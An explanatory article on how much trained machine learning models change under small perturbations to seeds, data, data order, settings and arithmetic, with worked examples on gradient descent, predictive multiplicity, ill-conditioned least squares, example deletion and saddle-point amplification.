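# Predictability of trained machine learning models under small changes in the learning process

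## What it means for a trained model to be predictable

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. Engineers choose the function's general form and gather examples. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs match the examples well. If the engineers repeat training with one small change, such as a reshuffled dataset, they usually get a different model. The difference may be too small to notice or may change thousands of answers, and the engineers often cannot tell beforehand which will happen. This matters to a hospital that retrains a diagnostic model and wants its patients to get the same diagnoses as before, and to anyone who tests one model and wants to draw conclusions about the next.

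### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from neural networks, which consist of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training changes the weights, which number from a few dozen in a toy network to billions in a large language model.

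Training requires a number, called the loss, that shrinks as the model's predictions get closer to the correct answers in the training data. For a model that predicts house prices, the loss might be the squared difference between predicted and actual price, averaged over the examples.

Gradient descent is the usual way to bring the loss down. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill:

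$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales each step. For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts $y = wx$ and trains on one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$. The loss is $(w-3)^2$ and its slope is $2(w-3)$. At a starting weight of 1 the slope is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves the weight to 1.4 and cuts the loss from 4 to 2.56. The second step moves the weight to 1.72, and the steps keep getting shorter as the weight nears 3.

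In a model with many weights, the slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others. Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this creates feedback, because a change to a single weight can alter the gradient and, through it, the next update of every other weight. Training also involves many updates. A worked example in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), with only 20 units between input and output, takes 100,000 steps. Any difference after the first step passes through 99,999 more, which may shrink or enlarge it.

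The full gradient takes a lot of computation on a large dataset, so engineers estimate it from a small set of examples at a time, called a batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates this with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which make 20 steps per epoch. The computer typically reshuffles the examples between epochs.

A random number generator produces the shuffles and the starting weights. The generator starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds another random element found in many networks, the temporary switching-off of some units during training. The remaining choices are settings, called hyperparameters: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, and the shape of the network. A training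 run is one complete execution of the procedure, ending in one model.

### Training as a map

All of this fits into one line:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = F(\theta_0, D, o, h, \varepsilon)$$

The training map $F$ gives a model's final weights from five inputs: the starting weights ($\theta_0$), the training data ($D$), the order of the data and any other random choices made during training ($o$), the settings ($h$), and tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic ($\varepsilon$). *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this map that repeats a single update step and combines batch sampling, random alterations of the examples and hardware effects into one noise term. When this noise is held fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting weights.

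So training is an ordinary function, and the same inputs give the same output. This also holds in practice, provided that the arithmetic is the same. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated runs without any randomness on a standard processor gave identical predictions. Faster chips often introduce rounding differences. *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of a question-answering system, reports a rerun with the same seed and data file in which the average score was 0.5333 instead of 0.5343.

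A perturbation is a small change, deliberate or accidental, to one of the inputs of the training map or to its result. It can enter in six places:

- The starting weights. An experimenter might change the last digit of one weight, or draw all the weights afresh with a new seed.
- The training data. Someone deletes an example, corrects a label or alters a few pixels of an image.
- The data order. Two batches swap places, or a new seed reshuffles everything.
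- The settings. An engineer raises the learning rate from 0.100 to 0.101.
- The arithmetic. A chip adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds the sum differently.
- The finished weights. After training, someone rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory, or edits a few of them. This change does not go through $F$ at all, so no later training steps can enlarge it or correct it.

Sensitivity is the size of the change in the result divided by the size of the perturbation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one starting weight of a small image classifier by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, on the order of $5 \cdot 10^{-10}$, and trained it again with everything else equal. The final loss on test images moved from 0.352 to 0.343, which makes the sensitivity about 18 million. This figure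 is so large mainly because the perturbation is so small. Accuracy, the share of test images labeled correctly, went from 90.0% to 90.12%, a change that would hardly matter to a user who looked only at accuracy.

### Weights, single answers and aggregate outcomes

A forecast of a training run can be about the model's exact weights, its answers to individual inputs, or an aggregate outcome such as average loss or accuracy. A forecast may succeed at one of these levels and fail at another, and much confusion about whether training is predictable comes from not saying which level is meant.

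Identical weights give identical answers (again with identical arithmetic), and identical answers give identical accuracy, but neither implication holds in reverse. For example, swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with all the weights attached to them, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A large distance between two models' weights is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the models behave differently. For this reason, Kwok and colleagues measure the distance between weights separately from differences in function.

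Equal accuracy is just as poor as evidence of equal answers. Suppose two training runs, which differ only in their seed, each produce a spam filter, and someone tries both filters on ten messages:

| Message | Truth | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | spam |
| 2 | fine | fine | fine |
| 3 | spam | fine | spam |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine |
| 5 | fine | fine | spam |
| 6 | spam | spam | spam |
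| 7 | fine | spam | fine |
| 8 | spam | spam | spam |
| 9 | spam | spam | fine |
| 10 | fine | fine | fine |

Each filter classifies eight of the ten messages correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Run A's filter misclassifies messages 3 and 7, and run B's misclassifies messages 5 and 9. The filters therefore classify four of the ten messages differently, a disagreement rate of 40%. If both had misclassified the same two messages, their accuracies would have been the same, but the disagreement rate would have been zero.

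The highest disagreement rate possible at these accuracies is 40%. When every input has exactly one correct answer, two models can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 99% accurate can therefore disagree on at most 2% of inputs. High accuracy limits how often two models disagree, but it does not determine which inputs they disagree on. The limit does not apply to open-ended writing, where two good answers to the same question can differ.

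Real networks behave rather like the spam filters. Summers and Dinneen trained their classifier 100 times with different starting weights. The accuracies had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 0.23 percentage points, but pairs of models disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test images. Two models with accuracies near 90% can disagree on at most about 20% of the images, so the actual disagreement was roughly half the maximum.

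In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated one training procedure 60,000 times. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. One test image was labeled correctly in 36.2% of the runs. Someone who knows only these statistics can predict the next run's accuracy to within a few tenths of a point. Their best prediction for that image is that the model will mislabel it, which will be wrong more than a third of the time.

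A company comparing two training methods may care only about average performance, while a patient cares about the diagnosis they get. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained medical image classifiers 50 times for each combination of dataset and network type, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. Within nearly every combination, statistical tests found no significant difference between the models' accuracies. Yet between 1.2% and 50% of the images, depending on the combination, received different diagnoses from different runs. An image counts even if only one of the 50 models disagreed, but the upper figure is still very high for a medical tool. This phenomenon is usually called predictive multiplicity, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that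 regulators should treat it as part of how well a system performs for an individual.

Aggregate outcomes are not always easy to forecast. Average loss is the most predictable of them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across five runs with different starting weights and data order. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, at least when extrapolating from small models to large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which as few as 39% of tasks followed a reliable trend as models grew.

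### Random, sensitive and hard to foresee

The word "unpredictable" covers at least three properties, and a training run can have any of them without the others.

A process is random if chance affects its outcomes. Single outcomes can be unpredictable even when their aggregate can be forecast very well. For example, nobody can predict a single throw of a fair die, but the average of 10,000 throws will almost certainly be within about 0.05 of 3.5.

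A process is sensitive if small changes in its inputs make large changes in its result. Such a process need not involve chance. For example, the formula $y = 2^{40}x$ doubles a starting number forty times. If $x$ changes by one billionth, $y$ changes by about 1,100, and anyone with a calculator can work out that effect exactly before making the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic systems as deterministic, nonlinear and sensitive, so their erratic behaviour does not come from chance either.

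Whether a result is hard to predict depends on what people know and can calculate. Suppose an engineer raises the learning rate by 1% and keeps the seed fixed. This adds no randomness, and accuracy may change by only a tenth of a point, but the engineer will still usually have to run the training to find out whether accuracy rose or fell.

Philosophers disagree about how to draw these distinctions. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, argues that randomness is a special case of unpredictability, which he understands in terms of what an observer can know. On that view, every random process is unpredictable in some respect, but an unpredictable process need not be random. A die's average can be predictable even though its individual throws are not. Keeping the terms apart is also useful in machine learning because they call for different remedies. Fixing the seed removes the randomness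 from a training run but not the sensitivity, so the next small edit to the data may still change many answers.

Training also differs from the weather, the standard example of a sensitive system, in how exactly the starting state is known. Forecasters cannot measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and sensitivity magnifies their measurement errors. A training run has no such errors, because the computer stores every starting weight to the last digit. As Stein and Raidl stress, researchers have full access to the process and can run it. But they mostly lack a way to anticipate the result without running it, which is part of what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity and is close to what the philosopher Anders Søgaard calls training-opacity. This hardly matters for a toy network that can be rerun in seconds, but when a model takes months to train, a forecast that takes as long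 as the training is of little use.

Three questions about perturbations follow. The first is how much they change weights, single answers and aggregate outcomes. The second is what causes these changes, and in particular whether the size of a perturbation matters much or whether the training steps amplify almost any perturbation to about the same size. The third is whether the effects grow as models get larger. This is hard to guess because a larger model has more weights for a perturbation to act on, but it is often also more accurate, and higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement.

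## Linear models, where the effect of a perturbation can be calculated

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. A model of house prices might multiply the floor area by one weight and the number of rooms by another, then add the products. Training is simple enough that people can often calculate a perturbation's effect on paper beforehand. Linear models therefore show what makes a perturbation fade, persist or grow, and how much sensitivity can arise without chance or nonlinearity.

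### What gradient descent does to a small difference

The most common loss for a linear model is the squared error, and minimizing it is called least squares. If example $i$ has inputs $x_i$ and label (correct answer) $y_i$, the loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (x_i \cdot w - y_i)^2$$

The factor ½ only simplifies the formula for the slope. As a function of the weights, this loss is bowl-shaped. Its curvature in a given direction, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move in that direction, is the same everywhere. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature in every direction. For least squares, $H = X^\top X$, where $X$ is the table of inputs with one row per example, so the curvatures depend on the inputs but not on the labels.

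Let $w^*$ be a set of weights at the bottom of the bowl. The gradient at any other point $w$ is $H(w - w^*)$, and putting this into the gradient descent formula gives

$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (w_t - w^*) - \eta H (w_t - w^*) = (I - \eta H)(w_t - w^*)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the remaining error $e_t = w_t - w^*$ by the same matrix, so after $t$ steps

$$e_t = (I - \eta H)^t e_0$$

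The one-weight example in the previous section, with loss $(w-3)^2$, has curvature 2, so each step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance from 3 by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$. The weights 1, 1.4 and 1.72 are at distances 2, 1.6 and 1.28 from 3.

With many weights, the problem splits into separate one-weight problems, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. An error along an eigenvector of the Hessian stays along that eigenvector, and each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction.

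Now suppose that two runs use the same data and settings but start from slightly different weights. Subtracting one run's formula from the other's makes $w^*$ cancel, and the difference $d_t$ between the runs follows the same rule, $d_t = (I - \eta H)^t d_0$. This leaves three possibilities:

| Curvature along the direction | Factor per step | Difference between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and $2/\eta$ | between −1 and 1 | fades |
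| exactly 0 | 1 | persists unchanged |
| above $2/\eta$ | below −1 | grows, and changes sign at every step |

For a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the learning rate must therefore stay below $2/\lambda$. At exactly $2/\lambda$, the difference changes sign at every step but stays the same size. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a loss whose curvatures are 20 and 1, so the threshold for the steep direction is 0.1. Each step multiplies the size of the error along that direction by 0.8 at a learning rate of 0.09, and by 1.2 at a learning rate of 0.11.

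The sensitivity depends on the inputs, the learning rate, the number of steps and the direction of the perturbation, but not on its size. If the starting difference is a million times smaller, the final difference is also a million times smaller. If a real network amplifies tiny perturbations more strongly than large ones, the cause must be something that linear models lack.

In a linear model, the error $e_t$ obeys the same formula as the difference between two runs. A learning rate that makes the runs separate therefore also drives each of them away from the solution, unless a run starts with exactly no error in the unstable direction. Neural networks are different because their curvature changes as the weights move. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes networks whose largest curvature repeatedly rises above $2/\eta$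 and falls back, while the loss keeps decreasing over the long run.

### Differences that training never removes

Consider a model with two weights and a single training example, whose inputs are (1, 1) and whose label is 2. The loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$$

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, so the loss surface is a trough with a flat line along its bottom. The loss has the same slope, $w_1 + w_2 - 2$, with respect to each weight, so each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount.

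A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (0.1, −0.1) has the same sum at the start, takes the same steps, and ends at (1.1, 0.9). The perturbation comes out of training exactly as it went in, because the curvature along the direction (1, −1) is zero. Whether it matters depends on the inputs that the model meets later:

| Input | Prediction with weights (1, 1) | Prediction with weights (1.1, 0.9) |
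|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.1 |
| (5, −5) | 0 | 1 |

The two models agree whenever the two inputs are equal, as they are in the training example. A test set of only such inputs would show no difference between the models, however much they differed on other inputs.

A perturbation along (1, 1) behaves differently because the curvature in that direction is 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies it by 0.8, so about 1% of it is left after 20 steps. The perturbation grows if the learning rate is above $2/2 = 1$. At 1.05, for example, the factor is $1 - 2.1 = -1.1$, so its size increases by 10% per step and is about 117 times the original after 50 steps. By then both runs are far from any solution. Even in these runs, a perturbation along (1, −1) stays exactly the same size.

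Every linear model with more weights than training examples has flat directions like this one. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the general result that gradient descent does not change the part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training predictions. Starting every run from zero is one way to make the outcome repeatable. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that gradient descent from zero, with a suitable learning rate, reaches the best-fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, those weights are (1, 1), with a sum of 2, compared with 2.02 for (1.1, 0.9). Both fit the data equally well, and the run reaches (1, 1) only because it started from zero.

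Engineers can also remove the flat direction by adding a small penalty on large weights, known as a ridge penalty. If the penalty is $0.005(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, the curvature along (1, −1) becomes 0.01, and at a learning rate of 0.1 a difference in that direction shrinks by 0.1% per step. The difference takes about 700 steps to halve, but it eventually disappears, and both runs end at about (0.995, 0.995). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that with ridge penalties in general, the final weights don't depend on the starting weights, and if the penalty is small, they lie close to the smallest best-fitting solution.

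Something similar happens in at least one small neural network. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognize handwritten digits and calculated how each final weight responds to a tiny change in each starting weight. Along about 3,000 directions, a perturbation remained almost unchanged through training. Changing the trained network along these directions had virtually no effect on its answers to ordinary test images, but on images of random noise it had about as much effect as changes in any other direction. Unlike a linear model with a workable learning rate, the network also had about 500 directions in which training magnified a perturbation.

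### Ill-conditioning

The training data can also make a model highly sensitive, even when the learning rate is below the threshold. Suppose a model with two weights has two training examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), both labeled 1. Fitting the first example requires $w_1 = 1$. Fitting the second requires $w_1 + 0.01 w_2 = 1$, so $w_2 = 0$. If the second label increases by 0.01, to 1.01, $w_1$ stays at 1 but $w_2$ moves from 0 to 1, a sensitivity of 100.

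The two examples have almost identical inputs, and only the 0.01 difference between them provides information about the second weight. Mathematicians call such problems ill-conditioned. As in the flat case, the effect on predictions depends on the input. The prediction for (1, 0.01) rises only from 1 to 1.01, but the prediction for (1, 5) rises from 1 to 6.

Despite the high sensitivity, anyone can calculate the effect of a new label before refitting the model, because the second weight always equals 100 times the difference between the two labels.

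The standard measure of ill-conditioning is the condition number $\kappa$. For least squares it is the square root of the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Here the curvatures are about 2 and 0.00005, so $\kappa$ is about 200. *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021) gives a bound, due to the mathematician Per-Åke Wedin, on how far the solution can move. When only the labels change, the bound reduces to

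$$\|\delta w\| \le \kappa \, \frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|X\|}$$

where $\delta w$ and $\delta y$ are the changes in the weights and the labels, and $\|X\|$ is the square root of the largest curvature. With a label change of 0.01 the bound is about 1.41, and the actual movement was 1.

Changes to the inputs can have a larger effect. If the second label is 1.01 and its example's second input changes from 0.01 to 0.02, the second weight falls from 1 to 0.5. For perturbed inputs, the bound in *Solution of Least Squares Problems with Randomized Preconditioned Normal Equations* (2025) contains a term with $\kappa^2$ multiplied by the size of the fitted model's remaining errors. This term is zero if the model fits its data perfectly. If the model fits badly, the relevant figure may be closer to 40,000 ($\kappa^2$) than to 200 ($\kappa$). Better software cannot fully solve this problem. *Make the most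 of what you have* (2025) recounts how the mathematicians Golub and Wilkinson found that the squared condition number still matters to some extent even with a numerical method that avoids squaring it.

These figures describe the exact solution, which gradient descent may take a very long time to reach. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step in the example removes only 0.0025% of the error along the nearly flat direction. If two runs start at zero and stop after 1,000 steps, changing the second label from 1 to 1.01 in one of them moves its second weight by only about 0.025, compared with 1 at the exact solution. Stopping early therefore makes the model far less sensitive to its labels but more sensitive to its starting weights, because about 97.5% of any difference in those weights along the nearly flat direction remains after 1,000 steps. Both effects can be calculated in advance.

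### Deleting a training example

For least squares there is also an exact formula for the effect of deleting an example. Nobody has to fit the model again to use it. In the form that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves, with the symbols used here, it reads

$$\hat{w}_{-i} = \hat{w} - \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \, r_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the solution with all the data and $\hat{w}_{-i}$ is the solution without example $i$. The residual $r_i$ is the example's label minus the full model's prediction. The leverage $h_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how unusual the example's inputs are. The formula applies when the full problem has a unique solution and $h_i$ is not 1.

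As a check, take a model with one weight and three examples, with inputs 1, 2 and 2 and labels 1, 2 and 5. The sum of the squared inputs is 9, and the best weight is $15/9 \approx 1.67$. The third example has a residual of about 1.67 and a leverage of 4/9. According to the formula, deleting it lowers the weight by about 0.67, to exactly 1. This is correct because a weight of 1 fits the two remaining examples perfectly.

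An example can have a large effect because its label is far from the prediction or because its inputs are unusual, which gives it high leverage. The average leverage equals the number of weights divided by the number of examples. A model with 10 weights and 10,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.001, so deleting a typical example hardly changes the model. In the ill-conditioned problem above, with two weights and two examples, both leverages equal 1. Deleting either example leaves infinitely many solutions, so the formula no longer applies.

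Brown, Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient Statistics Perturbation*, needed a guarantee of this kind to protect privacy. They wanted to publish a fitted model without revealing whether any particular person's record was in the data, which requires that no single record can change the result much. Ordinary least squares gives no such guarantee, because one sufficiently extreme record can move the solution by any amount. But they observe that the solution is quite stable when every leverage and every residual stays below a limit. Their method first looks for a reweighting of the data that satisfies such limits, then adds a small amount of random noise to the solution.

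Deleting several examples at once is more complicated, because their effects do not simply add up. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, work out what happens when a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$. Deleting all the copies changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as deleting one. With three copies and a leverage of 0.3, the ratio is 21. While one copy remains it holds the model in place, so deleting the others looks harmless. Effects can also cancel, so that deleting a second example undoes part of what deleting the first one did. Influence functions, a popular shortcut for estimating such effects in larger models, miss these interactions and also leave out the division by $1 - h_i$.

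An exact formula gives the effect of deleting any chosen group of examples from a linear model's training data, but finding the group whose deletion would change the model most is much harder. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000, which is too many to check. Hu and colleagues point to a proof that a variant of this search is NP-hard even for linear regression, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

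For losses other than the squared error, the formula for deleting one example is approximate. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a version whose error shrinks as the dataset grows. It also shows that deleting an example moves the weights furthest when its inputs lie along directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

### A limit for convex losses

Many linear models have no exact formula for their solution. A common example is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. But its loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface. The loss therefore cannot have separate valleys, although it can have a flat bottom.

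This is enough to limit the effect of a single training example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, studied stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step using one randomly chosen example (or a small batch). They compared two datasets of $n$ examples that differ in just one, and made four assumptions:

- The loss on every example is convex.
- Its slope is never steeper than some number $L$.
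- Its curvature is never greater than some number $\beta$.
- The learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$ is never above $2/\beta$.

Under these assumptions, after $T$ steps the expected losses of the two models on any given input differ by at most

$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

The proof compares two runs that start from the same weights and draw examples in the same random order. At most steps, both runs draw an example that the datasets share. Hardt and colleagues show that such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart if the loss is convex and the learning rate is within the limit. On average, the runs draw the example that differs once every $n$ steps. Each run's weights then move by at most $\eta_t L$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\eta_t L$. The expected growth per step is therefore at most $2\eta_t L/n$. Summing this over all steps bounds the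 expected distance between the final weights, and multiplying that bound by $L$ bounds the expected difference in loss.

With a constant learning rate and one example per step, the limit is $2L^2\eta$ per epoch. If $L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the losses can differ by at most 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. Collecting more data does not tighten the limit if the number of epochs stays the same. The result is better when the curvature is at least $\gamma > 0$ in every direction, as it is with a ridge penalty, because the steps on shared examples then bring the two runs' weights closer together. If the procedure also keeps the weights within a bounded region and uses a constant learning rate of at most $1/\beta$, the limit becomes $2L^2/(\gamma n)$, however long training lasts. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 100,000 examples, this limit is 0.002.

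The assumption about slopes excludes ordinary least squares unless the weights are bounded, because the slope of the squared error grows without limit as the weights move away from the solution. The result is also only an upper bound on the average effect over random orders, so the true effect may be far smaller, and a particular order may produce an effect larger than the bound.

The central step of the proof also applies to a change in the starting weights. If two runs on a convex loss use the same examples in the same order, their weights never end up further apart than they began. Without convexity, Hardt and colleagues can only show that each step multiplies the distance by at most $1 + \eta\beta$. A factor slightly above 1 allows exponential growth over many steps but does not prove that any occurs.

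### The order of the examples

So far both runs have seen their examples in the same order, but changing the order can alter the result even when the model is linear and the data contain no errors. For example, the perceptron, one of the earliest learning algorithms, classifies an input as positive if the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is above zero. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and finds an example that the model gets wrong, counting a sum of exactly zero as wrong. It adds the example's inputs to the weights if the example is positive, subtracts them if it is negative, and repeats until no mistakes are left. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the algorithm does not specify which mistake to correct first.

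Suppose there are two positive training examples, (1, 2) and (2, 1). If (1, 2) comes first, the weighted sum is zero, so the algorithm adds the example to the weights, which become (1, 2). The weighted sum for (2, 1) is now 4, so it is classified correctly and training stops. If (2, 1) comes first, training stops with the weights (2, 1) instead. Both models classify all the training data correctly. For the new input (1, −1), the first model's sum is −1 and the second's is 1, so they give opposite answers, and nothing in the data favours either one. The example also features in the debate about training-opacity because it shows that training history can matter even in a small linear model.

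The order of training can matter in linear regression too. Suppose that a model with two weights starts at (0, 0) and learns two tasks, and that gradient descent fits each task perfectly before it moves on. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the label 1, and task B has the input (1, 1) and the label 2. Only the weights (1, 1) solve both. If B comes first, the weights go to (1, 1), which also solves A. If A comes first, they go to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5), and the model's prediction for A is now wrong by 0.5. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning forgetting. Repeating both tasks halves the error each time, so with enough repetition either order leads to (1, 1). Further repetition can't remove the effect of order in the perceptron, because its weights stop changing once it makes no more mistakes.

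When a linear model is trained on many tasks in sequence, a poor order can leave lasting error. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines orders that use the similarity between tasks to choose which comes next. In experiments, these orders reduced the loss faster than random ones. But the paper also constructs collections of tasks for which a single pass in such an order leaves a loss that does not approach zero as the number of tasks grows. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves limits on the expected forgetting when the order is random, so random ordering protects against the worst orders, although it makes a single run less repeatable.

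Other methods give the same result whatever the order of the examples. Exact least squares needs only two sums over the examples, $\sum x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum x_i y_i$, and apart from rounding, a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step is also unaffected by order, and so are some methods that take examples one at a time. *Linear Model and Extensions* describes one such method, an updating formula named after Gauss that corrects the weights after each new example in proportion to the error of the current prediction. The method resembles stochastic gradient descent but also stores a matrix that summarizes the inputs of all earlier examples. Once there are enough examples to determine the weights, every further correction yields the least-squares solution for all the data so far. In the two-task example, that solution is (1,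 1), whichever task comes first.

Naive Bayes, a method often used for spam filters, estimates how common each word is in spam and in other messages by counting. It then combines these frequencies as if the words occurred independently. If 30 out of 100 spam messages contain the word "prize", the estimated frequency is 30%, whatever order the messages arrived in. Deleting one of those 30 messages changes the estimate to 29 out of 99, or about 29.3%.

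## How small initial differences grow in simple nonlinear models

The loss of a least-squares model has the same curvature everywhere. This stops being true as soon as a model multiplies two of its own weights together. The smallest example has two weights and predicts $y = abx$. If its only training example has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, its loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

The slope is $-b(1-ab)$ with respect to $a$ and $-a(1-ab)$ with respect to $b$. Both slopes are zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, even though the loss there is 0.5 and the minimum is 0. The point (0, 0) is a saddle point, where the loss surface is level but curves downward in some directions and upward in others. Here the curvature is −1 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

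In a linear model, two runs move apart only if the learning rate is too high. Near a saddle, they can move apart at any learning rate $\eta$, because negative curvature $\lambda$ makes the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ greater than 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a small difference by about 1.1 along the direction (1, 1) and by about 0.9 along (1, −1).

Suppose one run starts at (0.001, 0.001) and another at (−0.001, −0.001). The first ends at (1, 1) and the second at (−1, −1), so they end 1,000 times as far apart as they began. But the product of the weights is 1 in both cases, so both models predict $y = x$ for every input.

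This growth stops once the weights have left the saddle, whereas in chaos tiny differences keep growing exponentially on average for as long as the motion continues. Around (1, 1) the curvature is 2 in one direction and 0 in the other, so at a small learning rate any remaining difference fades or persists. Most nearby starts also lead to the same place, and only those on opposite sides of the line $a = -b$ end at opposite solutions. For example, runs from (0.01, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.02) both end at (1, 1). The second leaves the saddle earlier, so the gap between their products grows from 0.0003 to about 0.33 before it disappears. If training stopped when the gap was largest, the two models would give very different answers.

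### Two features that always occur together

In a slightly larger model, the behaviour diverges too. Suppose a model estimates house prices, in units of \$100,000, from the number of bedrooms $x_1$ and the number of bathrooms $x_2$. In the training data these two numbers are always equal, and the price equals that number. The model predicts

$$y = a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2$$

The effective weights of the two features are $u_1 = a_1 b_1$ and $u_2 = a_2 b_2$. Any pair with $u_1 + u_2 = 1$ fits the data perfectly.

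The calculation is simplest for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which time stands for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Assume also that the starts are balanced, meaning that $a_i = b_i$ for each feature, and that the inputs are scaled so that their average square is 1. Each $a_i$ then grows at the rate $b_i(1 - u_1 - u_2)$ and each $b_i$ at the rate $a_i(1 - u_1 - u_2)$, which gives

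$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2u_i(1 - u_1 - u_2)$$

Both effective weights grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio $u_1/u_2$ never changes. If they start at 0.01 and 0.001, they end at 0.909 and 0.091. The initial gap of 0.009 has become 0.82. Swapping the two starting values swaps the result:

| House | Price if $u$ starts at (0.01, 0.001) | Price if $u$ starts at (0.001, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
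| 2 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms | \$200,000 | \$200,000 |
| 3 bedrooms, 1 bathroom | \$282,000 | \$118,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms | \$118,000 | \$282,000 |

The two models agree on every house like those in the training data. An ordinary linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ can represent exactly the same functions, but its training leaves the gap between the weights unchanged, so starting values of 0.01 and 0.001 would end at 0.5045 and 0.4955. Multiplying weights amplifies the gap by a factor of $1/(0.01 + 0.001)$, or about 91, and smaller starting values amplify it more. The ratio does not change, however, and the larger value is still ten times the smaller at the end of training.

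A temporary disturbance can have the same effect as an unequal start. If both effective weights begin at 0.001 but the bathroom numbers are missing until $u_1$ has reached 0.01, the model again ends at 0.909 and 0.091, however long it trains on complete data afterwards. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports this kind of lasting effect in networks with two pathways and finds that it is stronger when the pathways are deeper.

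### Greater depth

Now let each feature pass through $L$ weights instead of two, all equal at the start. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = L\,u_i^{\,2-2/L}(1 - u_1 - u_2)$$

With three or more weights, the larger effective weight also grows by a larger percentage, so their ratio increases during training. When $L = 3$, the difference $u_2^{-1/3} - u_1^{-1/3}$ stays constant. For starting values of 0.01 and 0.001, this difference is $10 - 4.64 = 5.36$, and the only pair that has this difference and adds up to 1 is about 0.996 and 0.004.

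| Weights multiplied per feature | Final $u_1$ (start 0.01) | Final $u_2$ (start 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5045 | 0.4955 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

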